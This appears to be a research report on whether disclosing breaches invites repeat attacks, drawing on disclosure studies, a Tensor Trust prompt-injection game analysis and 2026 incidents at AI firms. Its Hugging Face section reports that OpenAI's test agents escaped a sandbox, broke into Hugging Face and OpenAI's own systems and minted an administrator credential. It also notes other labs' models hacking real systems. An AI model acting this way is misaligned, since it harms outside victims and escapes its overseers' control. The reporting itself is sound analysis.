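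Kidnapping is an imperfect comparison for data theft because a kidnapper who has released a hostage needs a new kidnapping to demand more money, whereas a data thief can keep a copy and return at any time, as PowerSchool's customers discovered. Kidnapping research is therefore relevant to whether payments attract new attacks, but not to repeat extortion with the same material. Refusing ransoms should also have a stronger effect on ordinary cybercriminals than on political kidnappers, who often want something other than money.

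All these studies concern what governments and companies did. *Captivating News in Colombia* (Aparicio and Jetter, 2020) tried to measure the effect of publicity itself. Between 2002 and 2008, Colombians debated whether the government should release imprisoned members of the FARC, a guerrilla group, in exchange for hostages who were politicians, officials or soldiers. If news about the proposal raised the FARC's hopes of an exchange, the group should have kidnapped more of these people and fewer people for ransom.

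An expected wave of kidnappings could itself cause news coverage, so simply comparing coverage with later kidnappings would not show whether coverage led to them. Aparicio and Jetter therefore used changes in coverage caused by foreign disasters. The newspaper *El Tiempo* published fewer articles about the exchange on days when many people died in disasters in the ten countries where most Colombian emigrants lived. Those disasters had no obvious connection with the FARC's plans, so the resulting changes in coverage were close to random.

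One extra article about the proposed exchange led to an estimated 1.8 more political kidnappings and 3.8 fewer kidnappings for ransom over the next ten days. A simple comparison of coverage and kidnappings had shown almost no relationship. The effect appeared whether the article supported or opposed the exchange, and whether or not it contained new information, so attention alone may have caused it. The exchange never took place, so news that a company is considering paying an extortionist might also encourage attackers, even if the company never pays.

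But publicity in Colombia seems to have changed whom the FARC kidnapped more than how many, since the estimated fall in ransom kidnappings was larger than the rise in political ones. The estimates also assume that disasters affected the FARC only by displacing news about the exchange. A major earthquake would also push other stories about the conflict out of the newspaper, including reports of recent kidnappings, and the FARC might have responded to the absence of those stories instead.

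## Publishing the technical details of an attack

Colombian newspapers told the FARC that the government might negotiate, but they didn't explain how to kidnap anyone. Most breach notices don't explain how to carry out an attack either. Other attackers who read that someone copied customer records in May learn that a break-in worked, which might change how they rate the company as a target. A technical report that names the faulty software and explains how the intruder used it also gives them a method.

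In the extortionist's calculation, publishing an attack method raises *p*, the chance that an attempt gets in, or lowers *c*, the cost of trying, at every company with the same weakness. If the company that published the method has already fixed its systems, most of the added risk falls on others. The best evidence on the size of this risk comes from software flaws, because researchers can usually find out when a flaw and its fix became public.

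### Attacks on secret, published and patched flaws

*Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) uses recordings from 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers that record attacks. Attacks on a honeypot are easier to identify than attacks on a working computer because a honeypot has no legitimate users. The recordings were made in nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. The researchers picked 328 software flaws at random from a public database and searched the recordings for attempts to exploit each one.

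They classed a flaw as secret if it was not yet public, published if it was public but had no patch (an update that removes the flaw), and patched if it was public and had one. They could recognise attacks on secret flaws by searching the old recordings after those flaws became public.

Arora and colleagues estimated the effects in two ways. They compared how average attacks on each group of flaws changed from one period to the next, and they ran a regression that compared each flaw with itself over time. The table gives the estimated change in daily attacks per flaw on each honeypot. The middle column gives the group comparison with an error corrected.

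| Event | Group averages, as published | Group averages, corrected | Each flaw compared with itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| A secret flaw becomes public without a patch | +0.74 | +0.27 | +0.11 |
| A flaw that is already public gets a patch | −0.48 | +0.02 | +0.17 |
| A secret flaw becomes public with a patch | +0.25 | +0.29 | +0.28 |

The main error is a wrong sign. Average attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 a day to 0.28 between two periods in January 2003, but the researchers entered this as a rise of 1.96. Correcting the sign and a few smaller mistakes removes the apparent benefit of patching a known flaw and shrinks the effect of publishing by almost two thirds. The remaining effect comes from a fall in attacks on secret flaws after the first period, when the average was 2.38 with a standard error of 2.22. A few heavily attacked flaws could have produced that fall by chance.

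The regression is more reliable, though its estimates are also imprecise. It suggests that attacks increase when a flaw becomes public and again when a patch comes out. A patch can help attackers because it shows them what was wrong, and many users are slow to install it. On average, the first attack came 40 days after publication for flaws published without a patch and 16 days after for those published with one.

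In another model that allowed for the passage of time, attacks jumped after publication and then declined. That model also implied that patching a known flaw prevents about 31 attacks a day on each honeypot, which is hard to believe, since published flaws attracted an average of only 0.45 attacks a day.

The study therefore gives better evidence for the direction of publishing's effect than for its size. Only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks. Honeypots also record attempts, and a rise in attempts does little harm if most users have installed the patch. Arora and colleagues point out that honeypots can't detect attacks aimed at a particular organisation, the kind a leading AI developer has most reason to fear.

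### Earlier and wider attacks

Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, studied real companies instead of decoys. They compared flaws announced to everyone at once (full disclosure) with flaws that the discoverer first reported privately to the software's maker or to security companies. After full disclosure, attacks began sooner and reached more of the potential targets, but the total number of attacks was about the same.

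The data were 2.4 billion alerts from 960 firms' intrusion detection systems, which monitor network traffic for signs of known attacks. *Should people who discover a software vulnerability make the information public?* (2016), an article for LSE Business Review, reports that attacks also ended sooner after full disclosure. Attackers abandon a method once it stops working, so the article infers that companies had put defences in place faster. It therefore doesn't conclude that private reporting is always better.

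The same number of attacks can do different amounts of damage, depending on how many come before the flaw is patched. Suppose a flaw attracts 1,000 attacks whether it is fully disclosed or reported privately, and a company takes 30 days to install the patch. If 400 of the attacks come in those 30 days after full disclosure, and 200 after a private report, full disclosure doubles the company's exposure. But if the publicity makes the company install the patch in ten days, when only 150 attacks have come, the company is better off than it would be after a private report. Mitra and Ransbotham found that full disclosure had a larger effect in periods when many flaws were announced, perhaps because attackers take advantage of overworked security staff.

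Keeping a flaw secret doesn't protect anyone from attackers who already know about it. In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) looked for attacks that used flaws that were not yet public. They took malicious files that antivirus software had linked to known flaws and searched download records from 11 million computers to see when those files first appeared. They found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, for an average of 312 days. Eleven of these were not previously known to have been used before disclosure.

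Before disclosure, attacks on 15 of the 18 flaws reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. After disclosure, the volume of attacks grew by as much as 100,000 times. Bilge and Dumitras measured volume by counting different malicious files. Attackers can repackage one attack as many files, but the researchers doubt that this explains the whole increase. Some flaws may also have become public because attacks on them were already spreading, in which case disclosure didn't cause all of the growth.

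Publishing the details of an attack could leave an AI developer facing many less skilled attackers instead of a few skilled ones. It may also be the quickest way to get other developers to close a flaw that a foreign government is already using to steal model weights. If nobody is using the flaw, publication creates a new risk.

A more recent study gives some idea of how often defenders are ready before attacks begin. Pauley, Barford and McDaniel (2023), in *The CVE Wayback Machine*, recorded traffic to five million internet addresses at Amazon's cloud service over two years and found attacks on 63 newly published flaws. For 90% of the flaws, the first attack they saw came after publication, often soon after. For 56%, intrusion detection rules that could recognise the attack were available before the first attack.

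These rules would have stopped 95% of the attack traffic if companies had installed them immediately. The figure is much higher than 56% because attacks on a flaw continue for months or years after the rule comes out. Only 13% of the flaws had a rule before publication. Pauley and colleagues calculated that if the makers of detection systems had released rules on the day of publication for the flaws where they actually took up to 30 days, defences would have come before attacks for 65% of flaws. Warning these makers confidentially could therefore reduce the danger of publishing details later.

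Companies still have to act on what they learn. *Navigating Software Vulnerabilities* (Murciano-Goroff, Zhuo and Greenstein, 2024) tracked server software at over 150,000 American organisations from 2000 to 2018 and found that 57% used software with severe flaws even when secure versions were available. News of a severe flaw and its fix led some organisations to update, but not all. Whether they updated depended partly on how costly the update was to install, for example whether it was a small change or a major overhaul.

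### Less time to repair

Attackers now need much less time to use a published flaw than they did when most of these studies collected their data. The median time from disclosure to the first observed attack was 771 days in 2018 and 84 days in 2021, according to figures from the Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, reported in the newsletter Resilient Cyber. Gerlach (2026), writing for the security company StackHawk, gives an average of minus 23 hours for 2026, meaning the first attack comes before disclosure on average.

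The average can be negative even when most attacks come after disclosure. If attackers exploit nine flaws ten days after disclosure and a tenth 100 days before, the average is minus one day. ProjectDiscovery, another security company, explains the negative averages for 2024 and 2025 this way. The medians still show a clear trend towards faster attacks.

AI is one reason to expect it to continue. According to ProjectDiscovery, AI systems can write a working attack on a published flaw in 10 to 15 minutes for $1 to $3. It also cites a test in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, was given only descriptions of flaws and exploited 87% of them. In 2006, turning such a description into an attack took skill and time, which protected slow defenders for a while. A company that leaves the attack code out of its report but describes the flaw precisely may now be helping attackers more than it intends.

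### Attack reuse in Tensor Trust

Research on software flaws seldom shows who learned an attack from whom. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) could trace this in detail using data from Tensor Trust, an online game. Each player guarded a virtual bank account with written instructions to a language model, and other players tried to break in by submitting text. The game showed players the full text of every attack on their account and whether it had worked. The study covered all 563,349 attack records from June 2023 to February 2024, including tests that players ran on their own defences.

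Active players both send and receive more attacks, so a simple count of how often players reused attacks would be misleading. Chen and colleagues instead compared each attack a player received with up to five that the player never received, but that other players had sent to similar accounts in the previous 24 hours. Of the attacks that had beaten them, players used 10.0% against someone else within a week, compared with 0.03% of the matched attacks. Adjusting for the popularity and text of the attack left a difference of 8.8 to 10.0 percentage points.

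Players reused only 0.72% of the attacks that had failed against them. They also reused few of the attacks that got a promising reply from the model but were scored as failures. Proof that an attack works therefore seems to be a large part of why players copy it. A breach report provides this proof along with the method, unlike a researcher's warning about a flaw that nobody has used.

Seeing a successful attack changed which attacks players used, but it didn't seem to make them start attacking. Players were about equally likely to attack someone in the following week whether the attack on them had succeeded or failed. Reuse was concentrated among players who already attacked often, and only six of the 3,244 attackers began with a text they had received.

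Better methods can increase the number of successful attacks even if the number of attempts stays the same. Players succeeded 16.4% of the time when they attacked with a text they had previously received, compared with 4.1% when they were the first to use a text. Part of this gap exists because players chose to copy attacks that had already worked, so it doesn't measure how much a given player's results improved.

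The records helped defenders too. Most players whose accounts were breached didn't return to the game within a week. Of those who did, 78% had changed their defence by then, and 45% had used the same or a very similar attack on someone else. After a player changed their defence, the success rate of similar attacks against them fell by 24.5 percentage points relative to other defenders over the same period (95% confidence interval 13 to 36). This estimate uses only 203 of the 12,531 breaches, because the others lacked enough attacks before and after the change for a comparison.

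The game differs from a company's public disclosure. Players saw the attack records privately, so the study is closer to a test of confidential reporting to victims. They reused the attacks against other players, so the results don't show whether disclosure brings attackers back to the original victim. Attacking was also an allowed and rewarded part of the game, with only virtual money at stake. Someone at an AI company who receives a confidential breach report has far less reason to use it to attack a competitor. But a public report would reach people who are already attacking AI companies, and in the game, players who were already attacking others were the most likely to copy a successful attack.

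Chen and colleagues suggest testing whether defenders could repair their systems as well from a description of the attack as from its full text. The game can't show this, because every player could see the full text.

### Private reports to French maritime organisations

Defenders in the game had just lost money and could see why, but a warning about a weakness that nobody has yet exploited may be easier to ignore. In *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector*, Vallet and Monnier (2026) examined the internet-facing systems of 129 shipping companies, ports and related organisations in March 2026. They emailed reports on 43 of the organisations' internet domains, listing the weaknesses they had found and advice on fixing them, and checked again in November.

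| | Report sent | No report |
|---|---|---|
| Serious weaknesses checked again | 44 | 35 |
| Fixed by November | 23 (52%) | 19 (54%) |
| Still present | 21 | 16 |

The reports made no measurable difference, but the groups are small. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 24 percentage points fewer repairs to 20 points more, so a useful effect could easily have gone undetected. The researchers did not assign the reports at random, and their records of who received one are incomplete, so some organisations in the "no report" group may have had one.

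The maritime newspaper *Le marin* published a summary of the research on 4 April, about a month after the first reports went out. The article may have prompted organisations in both groups to check their systems. If so, the comparison would measure only what a private report adds to general publicity.

Private warnings worked better in a study cited by Vallet and Monnier. It looked at Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software that became public in 2014, and found that operators who received a notice installed the patch faster than a control group. Heartbleed was already famous, so these operators had probably heard of the danger and learned from the notice that it applied to them. The French organisations received a single email about less well-known problems, with no follow-up and no authority behind it. An AI developer that warns its competitors in confidence shouldn't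 assume that they will act, even if it gives them all the details they need.

### When detail helps defenders more than attackers

Swire's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004) compares how much disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Publishing details helps defenders most when many organisations share a weakness and nobody can reach them all privately, and least when the defenders are few, know each other and can be ordered to make repairs, as in an army.

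Publishing the details of a flaw in software that thousands of companies use can help those companies protect themselves. If the flaw is a mistake in how one AI developer set up access to its own model weights, only that developer can correct it. Other developers might still learn from a general account of what went wrong, but a map of that developer's network would mainly help the next intruder.

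Swire also argues that secrecy protects a system less when attackers can try repeatedly with little effort or risk, since they will find the weakness anyway. This applies to a public chatbot, which anyone can test thousands of times, but less to the systems that store model weights, where a failed attempt may alert the security team. Keeping the details of those systems secret should therefore protect them for longer.

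Even when many developers share a weakness, the speed of repairs can determine whether publishing its details reduces breaches. Suppose 20 AI developers use the same faulty software, and one group of attackers is secretly breaking into one developer a month. If the flaw stays secret for ten months, ten developers are breached. If someone publishes the details and 16 developers install the patch before attackers can act, at most four are breached. But if only five patch in time and attackers reach 12 of the other 15, publication has led to 12 breaches instead of ten. Attackers can now use a new flaw within hours, so the case for publishing full details depends heavily on whether a patch is ready and how many defenders have installed it. This is the reasoning behind releasing details in stages.

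Some details also help defenders much more than attackers. If a developer publishes the internet addresses an intruder used, other companies can search their own records for them, while a new attacker learns almost nothing about how to break in. The original intruder may change addresses once the list is public, so it could be better to share it privately first. A working copy of the attack helps attackers more than defenders, particularly once defenders have a patch or a detection rule and no longer need the copy.

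## Intrusions and thefts at AI companies, and what followed each disclosure

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from organisations that don't develop AI. A few AI companies have now had intrusions that became public, and some of them, or companies connected to them, had another incident afterwards. For each pair, the dates show whether the disclosure came before the second incident. It also matters whether the disclosure contained anything the later intruder needed and didn't already have.

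| Incident | When it happened | When it became public, and who revealed it | What the intruder reached | Later incident | Could the disclosure have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's staff forum | Early 2023 | 2024, *The New York Times* | Details of the design of its AI technologies | Data theft at its supplier Mixpanel, November 2025 | Very unlikely |
| Mercor | 2026 | 2026 | Data that outsiders later used | Unauthorised access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, 2026 | Possibly, by revealing that the data existed |
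| Hugging Face | July 2026 | July 16, Hugging Face | Internal datasets, credentials and private code | OpenAI's models entered OpenAI's own systems, July 19 | No sign of it |
| Fireworks, first breach | Found on October 6, 2026 | October 9, Fireworks | Customers' secrets, billing details, some datasets and incomplete models | Second breach, October 24 | Probably not |
| Fireworks, second breach | October 24, 2026 | November 9, Fireworks | Files that included some customer data | None reported by November 9 | – |
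| Cursor | October 2026 | October 29, Cursor | Archived code, support data and credentials | Blocked activity, November 1 | Unlikely, since the attacker was already active there |
| Anthropic's business systems | October 2026 | October 2026, Cathedral | Some customers' contact and account details | None known | – |

### OpenAI's 2023 breach

In early 2023, a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI staff discussed the company's products and technologies. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*, which summarises reporting by *The New York Times*, says the hacker stole details about the design of OpenAI's technologies. The hacker is not thought to have reached training data, algorithms or customer data.

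OpenAI told its staff and board about the breach in April 2023 but didn't tell the public. Its reasons were that the hacker had taken no customer or partner data and seemed to be an individual without government ties. The public learned of the breach from the *Times* in 2024, more than a year later.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a technical program manager at OpenAI, thought the breach mattered for national security because a state such as China could have got into the same systems. Keeping the breach secret may have stopped other attackers from learning that a lone hacker could succeed. It also spared OpenAI public pressure that might have made it improve its security faster.

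This case allows only a weak comparison of the company before and after publicity. There is no public record of another intrusion during the months when the company kept this one quiet, but it could have kept a second one quiet too. Ilia Kolochenko, a security executive and lawyer, told ITPro there was a strong possibility that this incident was "not the only one".

The later incident in the table happened in November 2025, more than a year after the *Times* story. An attacker exported data from Mixpanel, a company that OpenAI used to analyse activity on its website for software developers. According to OpenAI, the data identified some of the site's users and a limited number of ChatGPT users, but included no chats, passwords or payment details. The *Times* story was about a break-in at OpenAI's staff forum, so it would have been little help to anyone trying to get into Mixpanel.

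OpenAI did tell its users about the theft of customer data from Mixpanel. The two cases suggest that thefts of customer data are more likely to become public than thefts of research secrets, even though the secrets may be worth more to a rival developer.

### Mercor and Claude Mythos

Mercor finds specialists to help AI companies train their models, so a breach there can expose information about several developers. After a breach at Mercor in 2026, unauthorised people used the exposed data to gain access to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had limited to selected organisations because of its hacking ability.

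As with PowerSchool, the later victim was not the company first breached. The exposed data would have been just as useful to the intruders if Mercor had disclosed nothing.

Publicity might still have helped the later intruders if they learned from it that the data existed and was worth looking for, but not if they got the data directly from the thieves. This is the only case in the table where publicity could plausibly have contributed to a later intrusion, and it's unclear whether it did.

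Silence would also have had a drawback, because Anthropic could change whatever the data revealed about its systems only if it knew the data had leaked. A confidential report from Mercor would have been enough, provided it arrived before the intruders used the data.

### Hugging Face and OpenAI's models

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, disclosed an intrusion it had detected that week. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack carried out from start to finish by a system of AI agents that acted without a person directing each step. The agents accessed some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the models it offers to the public.

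Hugging Face didn't yet know whose agents they were. Five days later, OpenAI announced that they were its own. According to *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking ability in a closed environment with limited internet access. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face to pursue the test's goal. Hugging Face co-founder Clément Delangue said the company had suspected a leading AI developer because the agent was so sophisticated.

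The full extent of the incident took weeks to emerge. Fortune (2026) reported on July 29 that the agents had also reached a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. OpenAI published a technical report on August 26. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, the report revealed that the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. It also revealed that a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and the staff on call had decided the test didn't need to stop.

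On July 19, three days after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI's agents broke into OpenAI's own internal systems. They could read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator-level access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure. OpenAI says the agents were trying to complete tests, and there's no sign that they had read Hugging Face's notice or needed anything in it. A study based only on dates would still count this as an intrusion at a second AI company soon after the first disclosure.

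In a separate test at OpenAI that day, another OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential. This is a clear example of event dependence, because the earlier activity made the later intrusion easier. The public did not learn of either until August.

The disclosures may have led to others. In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, though they might have said so anyway. If one company's announcement prompts other companies to search their records, or makes it less embarrassing to admit a problem, recorded incidents can rise without any rise in attacks, as they can under notification laws.

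OpenAI bore most of the visible consequences. It paused some work on its models and delayed the release of one, Astra. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company, and other states asked it to preserve documents. Hugging Face disclosed early and was the victim, so its experience is weak evidence of what a developer can expect after admitting that its own models caused harm.

Like LulzSec, these agents were not looking for money, so a reputation for refusing ransoms would not deter them. Published technical detail might be more of a concern, since an agent with internet access could read a report and act on it within minutes.

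### Fireworks AI's two breaches

Fireworks runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. Among known cases, this one comes closest to the sequence AI developers might fear, in which a company announces a breach and is then breached again.

On October 6, 2026, Fireworks found that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese technology site DoNews, dates the first public notice to October 9. On October 23, 14 days after the notice, attackers struck an outside cloud provider that Fireworks used, and on October 24 they reached Fireworks' own machines through it. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a Bloomberg report, also places the first disclosure in early October, before the second breach.

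The first notice contained little that would help an attacker. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that in the notice, Fireworks said an outsider had used the credentials to reach keys and tokens that a limited number of customers had stored with the company. Fireworks didn't explain how the outsider got the credentials, and still hadn't by mid-November. A reader would have learned that Fireworks held valuable keys, which was already fairly obvious from its business, and that someone had managed to reach them.

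The cloud provider's role makes it even less likely that the notice helped. The provider was a separate company that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. A new attacker inspired by the notice would have had to identify the provider, break into it and reach Fireworks' machines from there, all in about two weeks. That is possible, but two other explanations seem simpler. The attackers may have targeted the provider for other reasons and found Fireworks' machines there, or the first intruders may have learned about the provider while inside Fireworks' systems.

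It is unclear whether the same group carried out both breaches. In its November 9 notice, quoted by Greig, Fireworks attributes the second breach to "the unauthorized third party", which seems to mean the intruder it had already described. But Bloomberg reported that Fireworks had linked a criminal group only to the first breach and had given no information about who was responsible for the second.

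If it was the same group, the group learned little from the notice, except perhaps that Fireworks had detected the intrusion. Intruders who know that the victim has found them may hurry to take what they can or look for another way in. However, the group would also have found out when the stolen credentials stopped working.

There may be no clear answer to who was responsible. Fireworks described the attacks as part of a wave of "LLMjacking", in which criminals hijack a company's access to AI models and resell it. Google's security researchers say that some groups now specialise in breaking into companies and hand the access to others, who sell it. The second group can learn about a victim privately from the first, like the burglars who told each other about houses.

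LLMjacking also gives criminals a strong reason to attack a company like Fireworks whether or not it discloses anything. In some cases Google's researchers investigated, fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a day, and at some organisations they reached $1 million before the victim cut off access. A company that runs models for thousands of customers is an obvious target. Fireworks could therefore have been breached twice largely because it was already at higher risk than other companies.

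The short gap between the two breaches at Fireworks could be a coincidence. If a company like Fireworks suffers two intrusions a year, at random times, the chance of at least one in the 15 days after a notice is about 8%. If 50 such companies published notices, about four would suffer another intrusion within 15 days by chance, and those four would attract the most attention. Even if the two breaches were connected, the connection could have been the same criminals or the same stolen information rather than the notice.

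Fireworks detected the second intrusion on the day it happened. According to 杨, Fireworks had seen no further successful intrusions into its customer-facing systems between October 25 and the November 9 notice. The first notice was public throughout that period, so it did not lead to a steady series of successful attacks. The lack of further successful intrusions doesn't show that fewer people tried, because Fireworks was also improving its defences by replacing credentials, isolating affected systems and temporarily stopping customers from uploading and downloading some datasets themselves.

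The notice probably did not cause the second breach, though no public evidence rules it out. Investors remained interested after the first disclosure. A month later, Bloomberg reported that Fireworks was discussing new funding at a valuation of $30 billion to $40 billion, up from $17.5 billion in July.

### What happened to Fireworks' customers

Three of Fireworks' customers, Uber, Cursor and Notion, have traced incidents to the company. David notes that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three. Their timelines are better evidence about how quickly warnings went out than about the dangers of publicity.

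The intruder read Uber's data about drivers on October 7, a day after Fireworks discovered the misuse of its credentials and two days before the first public notice. Fireworks told Uber on October 9, and Uber then cut its connections to Fireworks, according to *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (Claims Journal, 2026), a Reuters report. *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses* (Lilly, 2026) puts the number of people affected at over 149,000.

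The public notice came after this theft, so it can't have contributed to it. A private warning on October 6 might have prevented the theft, if Uber had cut the connections before the intruder used them. Giving that warning may have been hard for Fireworks, which had only just found the problem and might not have known which customers were at risk. But when an intruder already holds working credentials, a delay of even a day or two can leave enough time for a theft.

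Uber's notice to drivers, dated November 10, didn't name Fireworks. The news site TechCrunch named Fireworks three days later, after Fireworks had already published two notices of its own.

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, suffered the most elaborate of the three incidents. The company says in *An update on our recent security incident* that an attacker obtained a key it had issued to Fireworks and used it to copy stored data. Some of that data contained more credentials, which let the attacker reach archived source code, customer support messages and other business data. On October 29, the attacker placed a malicious copy of an extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, in Cursor's marketplace. It stayed there for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 people may have received it.

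Cursor says its own monitoring systems detected the activity, after which it disabled the key. It doesn't say when the attacker obtained the key, so it's unclear whether a better warning from Fireworks could have prevented the attack. If the attacker took the key in the first breach, a complete warning on October 9 would have given Cursor 20 days to disable it before the malicious extension appeared. If the attacker took it in the second breach, Cursor had at most five days.

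Cursor disclosed its own incident much faster. On October 29 it announced that it was investigating, and by the next day it had published signs of infection and scripts that users could use to check their computers. Details like these help defenders much more than attackers. Cursor last saw attacker activity on November 1 and blocked it. This was probably a continuation of the same attack.

Early information about an intrusion can be unreliable. According to the timeline in Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), Fireworks said on November 2 that intruders had accessed a small dataset, which turned out to contain only artificial test data. Notion disconnected its systems from Fireworks by November 3, without waiting to find out whether any real data was involved. On November 6, Fireworks said that the intruders might have accessed customer data, and on November 8 it confirmed the final list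 of affected data. The list included transcripts of conversations with Notion's AI, most of which couldn't be traced to a particular customer. Notion contacted the affected customers the next day.

Fireworks' public notices changed in the same way. In October, the company had no evidence that the first intruder had reached customers' models or datasets. By November 9, its investigators had found that the intruder had reached both for a limited number of accounts. Researchers who relied on the first notice would have underestimated the breach's severity, and customers who relied on it might have done too little in response. An early disclosure is therefore most useful if it makes clear what the company hasn't yet checked.

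A warning can be useful even before a company knows exactly what the intruder took. Braintrust, a startup whose software monitors how AI systems perform, found suspicious activity in one of its cloud accounts on May 4, 2026. *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks* (Paganini, 2026) reported on May 9 that the company had told customers to replace the keys connecting their accounts to AI models, because the intruder might have seen them. A stolen key stops working once the customer replaces it, so this kind of disclosure can directly prevent later attacks on other companies.

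### Cathedral's intrusion at Anthropic

In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. Cathedral said the agents had reached salary records and internal messages, according to eSecurity Planet. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations with its models.

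The two companies disagreed about how serious the incident was. Anthropic said that Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of its bug bounty, a scheme that rewards outsiders for reporting weaknesses. Cathedral said it had followed research standards. Neither account is disinterested, since Cathedral is a security startup that benefits from the attention and Anthropic benefits from playing the incident down.

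Anthropic had little control over whether this incident became public, because the intruder wanted to publicise it. As in the LinkedIn breach, the company's statement added little to what other attackers could already know. No later attack is publicly known to have used Cathedral's account, but less than two months have passed.

As in several of the other incidents, the intruder also came in through another company's product. Mixpanel held OpenAI's data, Mercor's data helped outsiders reach Claude Mythos, and a key issued to Fireworks led an attacker to Cursor. An AI developer that says nothing about its own incidents would still be exposed to attacks like these. How quickly its suppliers warn it may affect the next attack more than whether it discloses its own incidents.

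### Model weights, extortion and distillation

None of these incidents involved a confirmed theft of a leading developer's finished model weights. The first Fireworks breach came closest, because the intruder reached incomplete model weights belonging to a limited number of customers. "Incomplete" could mean that the customers hadn't finished training the models, which might still run, or that some files were missing, which might make the models useless. The weights did not belong to one of the most advanced models, and the criminals appear to have wanted access to AI models that they could resell.

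The public accounts of the breaches at OpenAI, Hugging Face and Fireworks don't mention a ransom demand either. AI developers may well have received some privately, since a company that pays quietly has no reason to announce it. But we can't tell from these cases whether refusing or paying a ransom affects later attacks on an AI developer. The best evidence on that comes from ransomware victims and kidnappings.

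In September 2026, American security agencies warned that six AI firms based in China had run large distillation campaigns against the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). In distillation, someone sends a model a great many questions and trains another model on its answers. The second model picks up some of the first one's abilities, and its makers don't need a copy of the first model's weights.

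Distillation doesn't require a break-in, because it can be done by querying the model through the same service that ordinary customers use. The developer can look for suspicious patterns in its own traffic and close the accounts responsible, which it can't do with a stolen copy of the weights. Counting distillation campaigns as repeat attacks after an intrusion would therefore be misleading. They could, however, reduce the incentive to steal weights, because a rival that can get much of what it wants through distillation has less reason to risk a break-in.

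### How much a few cases can show

Fireworks is the only company in the table that clearly suffered a second successful intrusion within a month of its own public disclosure. Five incidents could count as first intrusions: those at OpenAI in 2023, Mercor, Hugging Face, Fireworks and Anthropic. Even if none of the other four was followed by another intrusion at the same company within a month of becoming public, one case in five would be compatible with a true rate of repeat intrusions anywhere from under 1% to about 72%. The five also aren't a random sample, because journalists pay particular attention to companies that suffer two breaches in a few weeks.

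The larger problem is that there are almost no known silent companies to compare them with. OpenAI stayed silent for more than a year, and its breach is known only because the press found out. Suppose that 30 AI developers suffered an intrusion last year, that ten disclosed it, and that three of those ten were attacked again, a rate of 30%. Disclosure would appear to add 30 percentage points to the risk if none of the 20 silent companies was attacked again, and to reduce it by 70 points if all of them were. Nobody could tell from the public record which of these extremes, or anything in between, was true.

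The undisclosed incidents probably differ from the known ones. Managers at listed companies tend to withhold information about more severe attacks, and AI developers also have less reason to disclose a theft that doesn't involve other people's data. Uber's drivers and Notion's customers had to be told because the data concerned them, whereas OpenAI kept its 2023 breach quiet partly because the hacker had taken no customer data. Thefts of research secrets or model weights, which matter most to rival developers and foreign governments, may therefore be the least likely to become public.

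The individual cases show more about how later attacks happen. The attacker who broke into Cursor used a stolen key, the intruders who reached Claude Mythos used exposed data, and an OpenAI model used material that earlier agents had left behind. None of them needed a public announcement. An announcement might still attract a new attacker, but at the companies whose incidents are known, what the first intruder took or left behind seems to have been the greater danger.

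## What the law makes AI developers report

Breach notification laws cover personal data but not model weights or research secrets. Newer rules fill part of this gap. Some apply to AI developers in particular, one to critical infrastructure and one to publicly listed companies. Most require reports to go to a government office that keeps them confidential.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Public? |
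|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | State Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in urgent cases | No, apart from an anonymised yearly summary |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | 72 hours | A state office | No |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A serious incident involving one of the most capable models | "Without undue delay" in the Act, 2 to 15 days in the code | The EU's AI Office and sometimes national authorities | No |
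| CIRCIA, once its final rule applies | A substantial cyber incident or a ransom payment | 72 hours for an incident, 24 hours for a payment | The US cybersecurity agency, CISA | No |
| Item 1.05 of Form 8-K | An incident that is material to investors | Four business days after the company decides it is material | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Yes |

### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

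- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a "catastrophic risk" causes actual harm, where the risk is of a model contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage
- the developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to provoke such deception

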